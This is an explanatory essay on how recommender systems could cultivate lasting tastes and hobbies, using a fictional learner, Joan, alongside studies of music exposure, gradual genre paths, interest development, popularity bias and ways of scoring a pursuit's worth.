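Recommending an unfamiliar genre for weeks makes sense if people come to like what they hear often. The *mere-exposure effect* is the tendency to like something more after repeated encounters, even without reward or explanation. However, *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which liking for music rises with familiarity, peaks and then falls, as it might for a song played too often on the radio. Experiments disagree about the details, but researchers widely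 accept that familiarity plays a large part in musical preference, according to *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022).

Porcaro and colleagues tested exposure to a whole genre instead of a single song. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not frequent listeners to electronic music, and analysed the results of 94. The study lasted 12 weeks, with music only in the middle four. Each weekday in that period, participants listened to a three-minute mix of four tracks, one hour in total. One group heard a different style every day, and the other heard only trance.

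The researchers measured openness on a scale from 0 to 5 by asking whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a week and so on, up to every day. Openness rose slightly over the four weeks of listening, but chance alone would produce such a rise about 5% of the time. For the difference that remained a month after the last mix, that figure was 16%. The typical person had started at 4, which left little room for improvement. The study also had no group that heard no electronic music, so the rise might have come from answering the same questions every week.

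Another test measured liking indirectly. People sorted pleasant words, unpleasant words and the names of electronic genres as fast as they could. Someone who is quicker when the genre names share a key with the pleasant words has a more positive association with the genre. The typical score fell from 0.065 to 0.008, where zero is neutral. If exposure had made people fonder of the music, the score should have risen. But the test used names such as "vaporwave" and "downtempo", and nobody had told the listeners which genres they were hearing, so it may be a poor measure of their response to the music itself.

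Participants' ratings of the daily mixes fit the mere-exposure effect better. Mixes that sounded more familiar tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.55 in the varied group and 0.72 in the trance group. This doesn't show that familiarity caused the liking, though, because a catchy track may sound familiar on first hearing.

In a survey at the end of the 12-week study, participants recalled being less open to electronic music and enjoying it less before the study. On a five-point scale, they rated their appreciation before the study at an average of 3.07 and afterward at 3.67. Because they gave both ratings at the end, the difference may partly reflect an expectation that they had changed.

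The clearest change was in people's beliefs about the genre. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly has acoustic instruments. After the listening sessions, only about half disagreed, while the trance group's answers hardly changed. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups partly at random, the variety of the music is a likely cause. People can learn what a genre contains without coming to like it.

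### A path from one taste to another

If a genre is too strange for a listener at first, a recommender could start with music close to what they already enjoy and move toward the genre in stages. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Delft University of Technology and the music video platform XITE.

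Their algorithm works from a map that places songs near each other if they share genres, playlists or listeners, or if they sound alike. The map links each song to its ten nearest neighbours. The algorithm then picks central songs from different parts of the listener's taste and of the target genre, finds the shortest chain of links between each pair, and adjusts the chains to equal length. A country fan who wanted to get into hip-hop might have one chain that runs through country rap and another through soul.

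Nobody knows in advance which chains a listener will enjoy, so the algorithm learns as it goes, using a form of Thompson sampling. It starts by assuming that every chain is equally promising. At each of six steps, it plays the next song from the 20 chains with the highest random draws, instead of only the top one. A like or dislike then changes the estimates for all the chains. If a chain's estimate is Beta(α, β), which has an average of α/(α + β), the new estimate is

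Beta(α + r × w, β + (1 − r) × w)

where r is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, and w is the similarity between that chain's current song and the one the listener rated. Both α and β begin at 1, for an average of 0.5. If the country fan likes a country rap song, the estimate for its chain rises to 0.67. A chain whose current song has a similarity of 0.8 to it rises to 0.64, although she hasn't heard that song. Sharing the feedback this way matters because a listener will rate only 120 songs in all.

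In the trial, each person chose a target genre and rated 120 songs within 14 days. Some heard the target genre from the start. Others approached it gradually, along chains chosen either at random or by the algorithm based on their feedback.

| Outcome | Target genre at once | Gradual, no feedback | Gradual, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14.3 | 42.3 | 47.7 |
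| Likes per target-genre song | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Final affinity for the genre, out of 7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The two gradual groups together gave clearly more likes per target-genre song than the people who heard the genre from the start. This comparison is fairer than the total number of songs liked, because the gradual groups began with songs close to ones they already enjoyed. Their affinity for the genre also rose from step to step, whereas the people who heard it from the start reported more affinity at first, but it quickly declined. The benefit of using feedback was too small to distinguish from chance with so few people.

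Only 21 of the 30 people who began the trial finished it, and some of them worked for the music video platform. The researchers didn't follow anyone after the last songs, so the trial provides evidence of liking within two weeks but not of a lasting taste.

In Liang and Willemsen's study, people who had chosen a distant genre found the typical playlist more satisfying and more helpful after a week than the personalised one, which seems to count against gradual paths. But their personalised playlist came entirely from the new genre and favoured tracks that resembled the listener's usual music in energy, mood, danceability and acoustic sound, so it was not a gradual path. Someone curious about classical music may have wanted to hear what makes it classical, and the least classical-sounding pieces wouldn't have shown that. The Delft paths end in the middle of the genre, so they would eventually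 take that listener to more typical pieces.

People who explore a new kind of music on their own streaming accounts seem to take a short version of such a path. Moscati and colleagues sorted the tracks on the streaming service Deezer into 128 clusters and followed 4,070 users through 2022. When people entered a new cluster, they tended to begin with tracks that were more popular and less typical than the cluster's average, then moved to less popular, more typical ones. In the researchers' fitted trend, the first track was about 9% further from the cluster's centre than average, and the tenth was about 23% closer. This supports starting at the edge of a genre, but also suggests that people are ready for its core after a handful of tracks. The figures exclude tracks that people played only once, so they represent successful entries better than ones that put people off.

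A similar path might lead Joan from clips about an actor to a clip of an artist sketching the actor's face, and then to a beginner's lesson on drawing faces.

### Seeking it out

Liang and Willemsen came closest to measuring whether people's own listening had changed. They compared each person's most-played Spotify tracks at the beginning and six weeks later. The tracks had moved 0.034 closer to the chosen genre, on a distance scale of about 0 to 1. The movement was somewhat larger for people who had begun with a typical playlist.

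The study had no control group without the tool, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the tool caused the change. The playlists were in participants' Spotify accounts, and the researchers had asked them to listen. Playing the assigned songs could therefore have shifted the average even if no one chose the genre independently, and a playlist more typical of the genre would have shifted it further. The measure also used the same four sound qualities as the playlists, so a listener who switched from dance hits to quiet acoustic pop could have appeared to move toward classical without playing any.

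How people used the playlists is more informative. About 32% said they had used the first one to find other artists or songs in the genre, and 27% said the same of the third. They mostly followed Spotify's suggestions or looked up related artists. This is close to seeking the music out, but it was self-reported and happened while the study was still sending them playlists.

Porcaro and colleagues observed something similar when they offered people a link to the full tracks after each mix. Opening it was optional and earned no extra pay. On a typical day, 15 people in the varied group opened the link, compared with 9 in the trance group. Yet the varied group seemed to like the music a little less, and some of its members explored even the mixes that the group liked least. People can therefore be curious about music they don't much like, so a recommender that dropped every style a listener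 rated poorly could end her exploration early. Interest in the links declined over the four weeks, though. The researchers also collected Spotify logs, but technical problems left them with data from only 66 accounts, which they used to describe people's habits rather than to test for a change.

The table shows what each trial measured and whether the participants had asked to change their tastes.

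| Trial | Trying | Tolerating | Liking | Seeking out | Asked to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian book app | Books added to a list | – | Satisfaction with choices, but not with the books | – | No |
| Six weeks of genre playlists | Reported plays | Repeat plays | Satisfaction with playlists | Partly, through Spotify tracks and reported searches | Chose a genre when invited |
| Weekday electronic mixes | Required | Openness to an hour of the genre | Ratings and word sorting | Partly, through optional links | No |
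| Gradual paths | Required | – | Likes and affinity | – | Chose a genre when invited |

None of the trials measured what people listened to or read on their own months after the recommendations stopped, and none recruited people because they already wanted a new taste. A listener who chooses a genre out of curiosity is closer to Callard's music student than one who is given a genre, but these listeners chose because a study asked them to. Someone who had wanted to understand jazz for years might persist longer, or be more disappointed by a bad start.

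A stated interest in novelty isn't a reliable sign of such persistence. Moscati and colleagues asked Deezer users whether unfamiliar musical styles intrigued them and made them want to find out more. Users who fully disagreed entered about 7 new clusters in a week, compared with about 8.5 for those who agreed. Across all users, the correlation between the answer and the number of new clusters was only 0.06.

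Nonnemaker and colleagues warn that if the platform chose the target instead of the listener, the same gradual method could lead people toward sponsored music or whatever earns the platform more.

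## From a first recommendation to a skilled hobby

The listeners in those trials only had to listen, but Joan wants to draw. She needs a skill as well as a taste, and learning it will take years rather than weeks. Robert Stebbins, a Canadian sociologist, called a free-time pursuit like this *serious leisure*, and he describes its six qualities in *Leisure Reflections No. 68*. People sometimes have to persevere through difficulties. They make a real effort, using acquired knowledge, training or skill. They have a "career" in the pursuit, with stages and turning points. They gain lasting benefits, such as a feeling of accomplishment or a finished painting. They share a social world with its own standards and customs, and they come to identify with the pursuit.

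Each quality is a matter of degree, and Stebbins doesn't expect a beginner to persevere like an established hobbyist. He counts pure fun among the benefits, but calls it the most fleeting one and says casual leisure provides it too. A feed that ranks by enjoyment therefore measures a benefit that people can get just as well from a gossip clip.

### Four phases of an interest

Stebbins mostly describes people who already have a hobby. Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development*, describe how people develop an interest. In the first two phases the interest is "situational", meaning it depends mainly on what is happening around the person. Something triggers it, and further encounters maintain it. In the last two phases the interest is "individual", first emerging and then well developed. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state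 curiosity to personal interest*, review the support people need in each phase, and a recommender could supply some of it.

Something novel, surprising or puzzling triggers the interest. Joan's feed might show her a ten-second clip of an artist making a flat hexagon look like a cube by adding three lines. The first reaction needn't be pleasant. Renninger suggests in *Interest and Motivation in Informal Science Learning* that disgust at dissecting a pig's heart could make a student want to continue.

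To stay interested, Joan needs repeated encounters with the subject, tasks she can manage and some connection to her own life. Yan and colleagues argue that curious people act only if the answer seems worth having and they feel capable of getting it. An easy task helps her feel capable. Joan could copy the hexagon trick on an envelope, then try it on a box in her kitchen.

In the third phase, Joan begins to look for lessons and ask her own questions, but a hard problem can still discourage her. Graded lessons would help, as would an answer to a specific question, such as why her cubes look flat. Some evidence suggests that outside direction is useful for a new interest. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, many people who were free to explore learning tasks mastered two or more, but high achievement was more common in a group given external instructions.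 A recommender could also introduce Joan to a group of other beginners at this point.

Once the interest is well developed, difficulty becomes part of the attraction. Joan would now benefit from demanding projects and honest criticism. Stebbins observed in 1979 that professionals get criticism from editors, coaches and conductors, and have colleagues who help them interpret it and tell them that progress will resume after a plateau. Amateurs get much less criticism and support. A life-drawing class where people discuss each other's work could supply some of both.

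Help that suits one phase can be useless or irritating in another. Renninger compares two students in a laboratory program, both composites of real participants. One loves physics and would resent following a prepared procedure. The other came because a teacher signed up the class, and doesn't know what to ask without a procedure to follow. A disappointing session wouldn't end the first student's interest in physics, but the second might never return. Bad recommendations therefore probably do the most harm at the beginning, when the platform has the least information about what the person can do.

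Researchers cite the four-phase model far more often than they test it. Rotgans and Schmidt, in *Interest Development*, point out that it doesn't specify how long any phase lasts or what marks the change to the next, so a platform couldn't simply calculate which phase Joan is in. They also doubt that situational interest can be maintained. In their view, people become interested when they notice a gap in their knowledge and lose interest once they fill it, so a teacher has to arouse it again with a new problem.

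They tested this in two four-week studies of science lessons in primary schools. In the first, 187 ten-year-olds in Singapore tackled a new problem each week, such as whether their eyes would adjust to the darkness of a cave. Repeatedly arousing the children's interest in the topic made their general interest in science grow more. In the second, 129 pupils took the same course, some with the problems and some without, and only those given the problems showed such growth. The evidence is modest, because the second study had only four classes, each assigned as a whole, and interest was measured by questionnaire. Still, it suggests ending a drawing lesson with a puzzle for Joan to work out on paper instead of automatically playing the next explanation.

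*The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development: Addressing Individual Differences* (Hidi and Renninger, 2026) adds that fluctuations in interest are normal. If Joan ignores drawing for a fortnight, a recommender shouldn't treat her as having given up.

### What people believe about passion

Joan may draw that conclusion herself if she thinks people find their passions ready-made. *Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) reports five studies of this "fixed" theory and the "growth" theory that interests develop. In one, the researchers showed students an engaging video about black holes and the origin of the universe, and most were fascinated, according to Stanford News (2018). The students then read a difficult article on the same subject. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?*, those with a fixed theory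 lost more interest, and the gap was widest among people who found the article hard.

People with a fixed theory were also more likely to expect limitless motivation once they found a passion, and were less interested in subjects outside their existing interests. The lower interest appeared even when the researchers had induced the theory themselves, so the belief seems to cause it. Nobody yet knows whether changing the belief has lasting effects, but a platform could at least avoid encouraging the fixed theory. If it tells Joan that she is "an art lover", she might take her boredom with the cubes as a sign that she isn't one. It could instead tell her that many practised artists found the cubes dull too, if a survey of them supported this.

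A lasting passion isn't always good for the person who has it. The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes *harmonious* from *obsessive* passion. Someone with a harmonious passion pursues it freely, can put it aside, and fits it in with the rest of her life. Someone with an obsessive passion feels driven to pursue it, often because her self-esteem or other people's acceptance depends on it, and it crowds out other things. Joan could fill a sketchbook a month with either kind of passion, so a platform would have to ask whether she can take a week off without distress. A streak counter might make a week off harder.

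### Signs of progress

Watch time can fall as Joan improves. Suppose that in January she watches a four-minute lesson to the end without picking up a pencil. In March she opens a similar lesson, sees what she needs in 30 seconds, closes the app and draws for 40 minutes. At four points a minute, the simplified value model from the beginning would give the January lesson 16 points for watch time and the March lesson 2.

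Better signs exist, but each needs information that a feed doesn't normally collect.

| Sign | How a platform could learn of it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | Joan uploads a photograph of the page | She may finish only easy drawings |
| Return after a failure | She reports that an exercise went badly, then tries it again | She may return because of a reminder |
| Practice away from the screen | A short question once a week | People may exaggerate or forget |

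The time people spend doing an activity does indicate something about their interest in it. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, people reported interest in tasks roughly in proportion to the time they spent on them, but they were doing the tasks themselves rather than watching someone else do them.

Platforms already record when people return to saved items, which is a clue to whether they are using them. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study of Pinterest, found that returns to saved items fell steeply within three days overall. Crafts, home decoration, health and event planning were exceptions, and people tended to return to them three to six days after saving. Someone who reopens a craft pattern may be working from it or just admiring it again, and in the same data art was among the subjects people returned to soonest.

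### Google's interest journeys

A recommender that supported a hobby would need to keep a record of the hobby across sessions. *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys* (Christakopoulou, Lalama and colleagues, 2023) describes such a record, built at Google. A *journey* is a series of items a person has used that all relate to one interest, need or goal, such as "playing the ukulele as a beginner".

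The system first sorts a person's history into journeys. It describes each video by a list of terms with weights from 0 to 1 and compares lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no terms in common. It goes through the videos in order and adds each one to the most similar existing journey, or starts a new journey if no similarity reaches 0.1. A language model then names each journey from its videos' titles, and the person could use that name to ask for more or less of it.

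In an invented example, a shading lesson has the terms "drawing" (0.8) and "shading" (0.6), and a gossip clip has "singer" (0.8) and "romance" (0.6). They share no terms, so they start separate journeys. A time-lapse of the singer's portrait has "singer" (0.8) and "drawing" (0.6). Its similarity is 0.48 to the lesson and 0.64 to the gossip clip, so the system adds it to the gossip journey. It does this whatever Joan is using the video for, because the terms describe only what the video is about.

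The algorithm sorts items well. When Christakopoulou and colleagues mixed pairs of learning playlists, it kept 82% of the items from a playlist together, compared with 29% for the better of two methods that used the same topics for everyone. They also checked about a hundred users' journeys against the next day's recommendations. The existing recommender served about one journey in ten, while searching the platform for the journeys' names served one in four. This comparison was biased towards searching, because the researchers searched for each journey by name and then scored the results by their similarity to that journey.

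One of their definitions also brings back watch time. For some tests, they counted an interaction as "valued" only if it lasted a minimum number of minutes and a model predicted high satisfaction, so the 30 seconds that sent Joan to her sketchbook might not count.

Christakopoulou's 2024 slides, *ALLY*, report a live test of an interface that let people choose a journey and explore it further. The number of engaged users rose by 2.63%, but total engagement rose by only 0.04%. The slides list assessing users' progress among the open questions. Companies can also use journeys for other purposes. In a definition quoted by Social Media Today, Pinterest gives the example of someone interested in summer dresses who is "ready to buy".

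A video platform has little evidence of what people do off the platform. Tempo, the system in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), infers long-term pursuits from screenshots of everyday computer use and lets people correct them. Its 14 testers gave the inferred pursuits an average accuracy rating of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to 3. The test lasted a week, which was too short to show whether the pursuits would last for months. Screenshots also miss offline activity such as drawing on paper.

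### Planning a path

Journeys describe what Joan has done so far. Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, propose planning what should come next, with mathematics that engineers use to steer machines. In its simplest form, the user's state changes according to

x(t + 1) = A × x(t) + B × u(t)

where x is the state, u is the set of recommendations, A describes how the state would change without them, and B describes their effect. The system looks several steps ahead for the sequence that best approaches a goal, with a penalty for recommending too much. The user then picks one of the suggestions, and the system plans again.

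Suppose Joan's drawing skill is 10, she loses a tenth of it each week, and each lesson adds 2. After a week she would be at 9 without a lesson or 11 with one. One lesson a week would never take her past 20, so a planner with a target of 30 would have to schedule more. The 2 is hard to estimate, because a lesson adds nothing unless she practises, and the feed can't detect whether she does. Jannach and colleagues note that even recommenders built for education remain hard to evaluate, since the right material depends on what the student is trying to learn.

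Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) took planning much further in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*. They imagined systems that would match people with hobbies, jobs and friends, perhaps before anyone felt the need for them, and concluded that "the perfect life is not an aspiration, but a well-computed path". In Callard's account, a person's values change through the effort of aspiring, which such a path would leave out.

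### Booms and lasting practice

In October 2020 Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a series about a chess prodigy, and Chess.com gained millions of members over the following months. Many people were also stuck at home in the pandemic, and streamers had begun to draw large audiences for chess earlier that year. Sign-up counts don't measure how much recommendation algorithms contributed or how many newcomers kept playing.

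A holdout group could answer both questions. Imagine a video platform recommends chess to 100,000 people and not to another 100,000. In the first group, 2,000 people join a chess site, and 150 of them still play every week a year later. In the second, 1,000 join and 120 still play. The recommendations would have doubled sign-ups but added only 30 lasting players. Chess sites could supply this data because they record every game, but no company has a record of what Joan draws in her sketchbook.

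A Google survey provides some evidence about continued use. Christakopoulou and colleagues sent it to about 12,000 users of an online platform. About two-thirds of respondents had recently used the platform for an interest they valued, and half of those had an interest that had lasted more than a year. One person wrote, "Got advice for some household repairs, was able to do it myself". Others were learning keyboard songs to perform or building games. These people were clearly practising something, but the survey covered interests the platform had helped with, so it would have missed the ones that came to nothing. A year-long interest could also be watching comedy, since entertainment was the most common kind of valued interest (50%), ahead of learning new skills (34%).

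Half the respondents relied mainly on the search bar to pursue their interests, and 20% on the recommendation feed. Christakopoulou and colleagues take this as a sign that the feed serves such interests poorly. The difference may also mean that people often start a project elsewhere and then go to the platform for instructions.

Causal evidence is missing for chess, crafts, music and drawing. None of this research compares people whom a feed steered toward a hobby with similar people it didn't steer, then checks who is still practising a year later. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists both long-term outcomes and the causal effects of recommenders among the field's open problems.

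### Watching instead of drawing

A recommender might interest Joan in drawing but leave her only watching other people draw. Jay B. Nash, an early leader in the study of leisure, called passive amusement of every kind "spectatoritis". Stebbins, more gently, divides the people around a pursuit into strangers, who support it from outside; tourists, who come for entertainment; regulars, who do it routinely; and insiders, who are exceptionally devoted. Audiences are tourists, and an ad-funded feed earns more by keeping Joan in the audience.

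Some watching is still part of learning. Renninger thinks that people with little interest in a subject need models of how to take part, and Joan probably wouldn't have thought of the hexagon trick herself. Once she knows enough to practise, though, every further lesson takes time she could spend drawing. A platform could test whether lessons are displacing practice by randomly giving some learners a lesson that leads straight into the next one, and others a lesson that ends with an exercise and offers nothing more on drawing until they report back. The second format would be working if those learners watched less and drew more.

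Joan may also try drawing for a few months and find that she would rather watch. That is fine, and she may enjoy portraits more because she knows how hard they are to make. But the platform shouldn't count the hours she spends watching time-lapses as evidence that it taught her to draw.

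## Scoring the worth of a pursuit without measuring its popularity

Joan thought of drawing herself, but a platform that suggests pursuits to people who have none in mind must choose among thousands. Predictions of what people will enjoy tonight don't show which pursuits are worth years of effort, so the platform would need some estimate of *worth*, the value a pursuit has apart from how many people choose it or how much they enjoy it at the moment.

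### Loving what is worth loving

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", which is why a pursuit's worth should matter to the person herself. She has to love something worth loving and act on that love, such as by creating, protecting or practising it. Admiring it from a distance isn't enough, so watching time-lapses would add little meaning to Joan's life, however good the portraits are.

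Wolf tests the idea on Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. In a variation by the philosopher Richard Taylor, the gods inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thinks this makes his life a good one. Wolf thinks it still lacks something, because his work achieves nothing. She adds that Sisyphus may even be worse off, since he must now be either deluded about stone rolling or too dull to notice that it is futile. He would still score highly on any measure of user engagement, retention or satisfaction.

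Khosrowi and Beck have a different objection to the usual appeal to preference satisfaction. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. They outline a research programme to work out which preferences bear on welfare, rather than dismissing preferences altogether. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that economists protect pluralism by declining to judge what a good life is, but this restraint becomes fragile when AI systems shape the preferences economists observe.

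A designer who accepts these criticisms still needs a standard, and Wolf declines to supply one. She suggests that useful activities are better candidates than useless ones, and challenging activities better than mechanical ones. Running, playing the cello and making pastry all qualify. She also thinks the time people spend on an activity should be in proportion to its merit. A fixed score for each activity would not distinguish an occasional sudoku, which is reasonable, from a life devoted to sudoku, which is not.

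Wolf comes closest to a measurable test when she says she expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time is valuable. She immediately doubts this, citing lawn-mower races and speed-eating contests. The test also still measures popularity, but over a long period.

### What popularity measures

Following a crowd can be sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where the other diners may know more than the visitor. But if they all came in because the place looked busy, the crowd is poor evidence that the food is good.

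The Music Lab experiment that Lerman cites tested how much difference this makes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) published it as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

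A song's share of downloads varied more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently, so popularity did not depend only on the songs. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was also wider in every world than in the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

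A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, displayed the songs' popularity ranking in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

"Best" in these results means most downloaded by people who couldn't see what others had chosen. Music Lab therefore separates independent popularity from popularity gained through copying, but it doesn't measure worth, since a catchy song that everyone forgets within a month could still count among the best.

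Recommenders also favour hits because they learn from records of behaviour, and popular items produce far more records. This *popularity bias* tends to make a system recommend hits even to people who would prefer something else. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) models the bias as a default by assuming that the system recommends a viewer's favourite title if it can identify it, and a hit if it can't. Suppose 100 viewers would most enjoy a moderately popular drama. If the system identifies this preference for 50 of them, it recommends a hit to the other 50. If it improves enough to identify the preference for 60, only 40 get the hit.

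The researchers, all employed by Netflix, checked this in an experiment with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the old recommender, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. None of the improvements targeted titles by popularity, but both recommendations and viewing shifted away from the most-played 5% of titles, mainly toward those between the top 5% and the bottom half. A standard index of concentration, the sum of each title's squared share, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%.

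Popularity bias is therefore partly a prediction error, and a company can gain by correcting it. But the bottom half of the catalogue hardly benefited, probably because those titles generate too little data, and an obscure craft would have the same problem. The improved system also still predicted engagement, and a moderately popular thriller isn't worthier than a hit just because fewer people watch it.

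### Judges, raters and editors

In a 1757 essay, David Hume suggested settling disagreements about taste by trusting judges who have practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. A century later, John Stuart Mill proposed asking people who know two pleasures well which they prefer. To turn Mill's test into a number, a platform could ask 200 people who have seriously pursued both drawing and chess which they would rather keep. If 120 choose drawing, drawing scores 0.6 against chess.

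When Mill's judges disagree, the majority decides, so his test is still a vote, though only among people who have experienced both pursuits. Somebody also has to decide who qualifies, and a platform that picked judges by follower count would be measuring fame. Even with better judges, it could compare popular pursuits more easily than obscure ones, because few people have practised two obscure pursuits such as bookbinding and bell-ringing.

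Wolf raises a deeper problem. If a competent judge's approval makes something valuable, it is unclear why an ordinary person's approval doesn't. If the judge only detects value, we still don't know what she is detecting. A designer could rely on judges without knowing what they detect, much as people used thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, but would need some independent sign that the judges were detecting anything.

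Trained raters can apply written criteria instead of their own taste. In *Public Service Algorithm*, a study at the European Broadcasting Union, Mel and Noir (2025) had experienced editors rate news articles for diversity, in-depth analysis, attention to the future and relevance across borders. Several language models rated the same articles, and the researchers report promising agreement with the editors. A platform could add the four ratings into a score that doesn't count clicks, and readers could see and dispute the criteria. These criteria wouldn't suit hobbies, so raters would need criteria closer to Wolf's usefulness and challenge. Language models might also rate popular hobbies higher, because their training data probably contains much more praise of chess than of lacemaking.

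*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes two public broadcasters that already use editorial aims in recommendation. Swedish Radio's journalists label stories that address its public-service goals. The Dutch broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. This differs from asking whether people liked a programme, since someone can find a documentary valuable to society without enjoying it. However, NPO's ratings still come only from people who watched the programme.

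Meese and Herbertson plan to avoid that limitation by asking a representative sample of Australians to rate articles from a popular news site. A model would then predict ratings for new articles, partly from the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things named in each headline. The researchers acknowledge that this input favours celebrities. If Australians rated stories about well-known politicians as important, the model could learn to associate fame with public value and give a story about a film star's divorce a higher score. The researchers had not yet run the survey.

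### Thick models of value

The ratings above record a verdict but not the reasons for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should use "thick models of value", which are structured enough to distinguish a lasting value from a craving, a slogan or a fad. A list of preferences can't do this, because it looks the same whether someone puts her career first out of ambition or under pressure from others. Plain-text instructions such as "be helpful" have the opposite problem, because they can be used to justify almost anything.

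They describe four ways to add structure. A model can count only what people treat as part of living well, rather than as a means to something else. It can require a connection to real practices or situations. It can check whether a value holds up across different people and circumstances, or whether one value improves on an earlier one. For Joan's drawing, "gain more followers" would fail the first test, but "notice how light falls on a face" could pass.

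The most developed example is the *moral graph*, from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews people about what they pay attention to in a difficult choice and summarises each value on a card. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser. The new value is wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, perhaps because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one. Each judgement adds an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, then gives high scores to values that many arrows point to, especially from other high-scoring values.

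Suppose most beginners judge drawings by how much they look like photographs, and a few people judge them by how well they show what the artist noticed. The less common value could win if people who have used both consider it wiser. The paper rejects averages, votes and bridging because they would miss this kind of learning. Popularity can still influence the result, because more people can judge a familiar value, which gives it more chances to receive arrows.

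In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. But they were deciding how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Nobody had used the method to compare hobbies, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

### Counting the people who stay

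The moral graph's definition of "wiser" depends on what people think after they have changed. A simpler way to learn from such people is to measure what share of those who try a pursuit keep it up. In this invented example, a platform compares two hobbies after a year.

| | Pursuit A | Pursuit B |
|---|---|---|
| People who tried it | 50,000 | 100 |
| People who kept it up | 500 | 20 |
| Share who kept it up | 1% | 20% |
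| 95% range for that share | 0.9% to 1.1% | 13% to 29% |

A has 25 times as many lasting participants but ranks lower by rate, which corrects for how many people tried each pursuit. More people may have tried A because of a television series or a prominent place in the feed, and neither would show that it suits the people who try it. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in who stayed.

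Smaller samples are much less reliable. If only five people had tried B and one had stayed, the rate would still be 20%, but the range would run from about 4% to 62%. Suppose a platform lists 1,000 obscure pursuits, each tried by five people, and the true rate for all of them is 5%. About 23 would show a rate of 40% or more by luck alone, and these would fill the top of the list.

Statisticians often deal with this by pulling estimates from small samples toward the average. The platform could add 100 imaginary people to each pursuit and assume that two of them stayed. A's score would remain at 1%, B's would fall to 11%, and a pursuit kept up by one of its five participants would fall to 2.9%. But a pursuit that all five participants kept up would score only 6.7%, well below B. The correction is reasonable, but it brings back some popularity bias, because a pursuit needs many participants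 before it can earn a high score.

A larger sample wouldn't correct for who chose to try each pursuit. Suppose a quarter of people who are looking for a hobby keep up whatever they try, compared with one in 200 of those who are only curious. If 80 of B's 100 people were looking for a hobby, about 20 would stay. If only 1,020 of A's 50,000 were looking for one, about 500 would stay. The two pursuits would be equally good at keeping each kind of person, and self-selection would explain the whole gap between 1% and 20%.

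A related problem appeared in the Netflix experiment, where subscribers with the improved recommender started 1.3% more titles that they watched for at least 45 minutes the same day, or to the end if the title was shorter. They also gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but the share of their plays that earned one fell slightly. One likely reason is that they tried more titles they were less sure about. Likewise, a successful campaign for A could lower its rate by attracting casual newcomers, even if it also helped some people find a lifelong hobby.

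A fairer comparison would take 2,000 people who want a new hobby, invite a random half to try A and the other half to try B, and include everyone invited in the results. This would still give only averages. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that people who visit the same places may differ in how they weigh the journey against the enjoyment. The paper suggests that a recommender should recommend nothing, or something safer, when the benefit to a person is uncertain.

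People also stay with pursuits they don't endorse. Some keep gambling, and some continue a hobby because they have already bought the equipment. The platform should ask those who stayed whether they are glad they did, and those who left whether they regret trying. If 200 of A's 500 and 18 of B's 20 were glad, the rates of endorsed persistence would be 0.4% and 18%. This is probably the most useful of the measures for recommending hobbies, because it relies on people who know what the pursuit involves and doesn't reward popularity. It still can't settle what is worthwhile. Taylor's Sisyphus would say he was glad he stayed, and Wolf asks why five thousand people couldn't be mistaken about value if one person can.

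### Who's to say?

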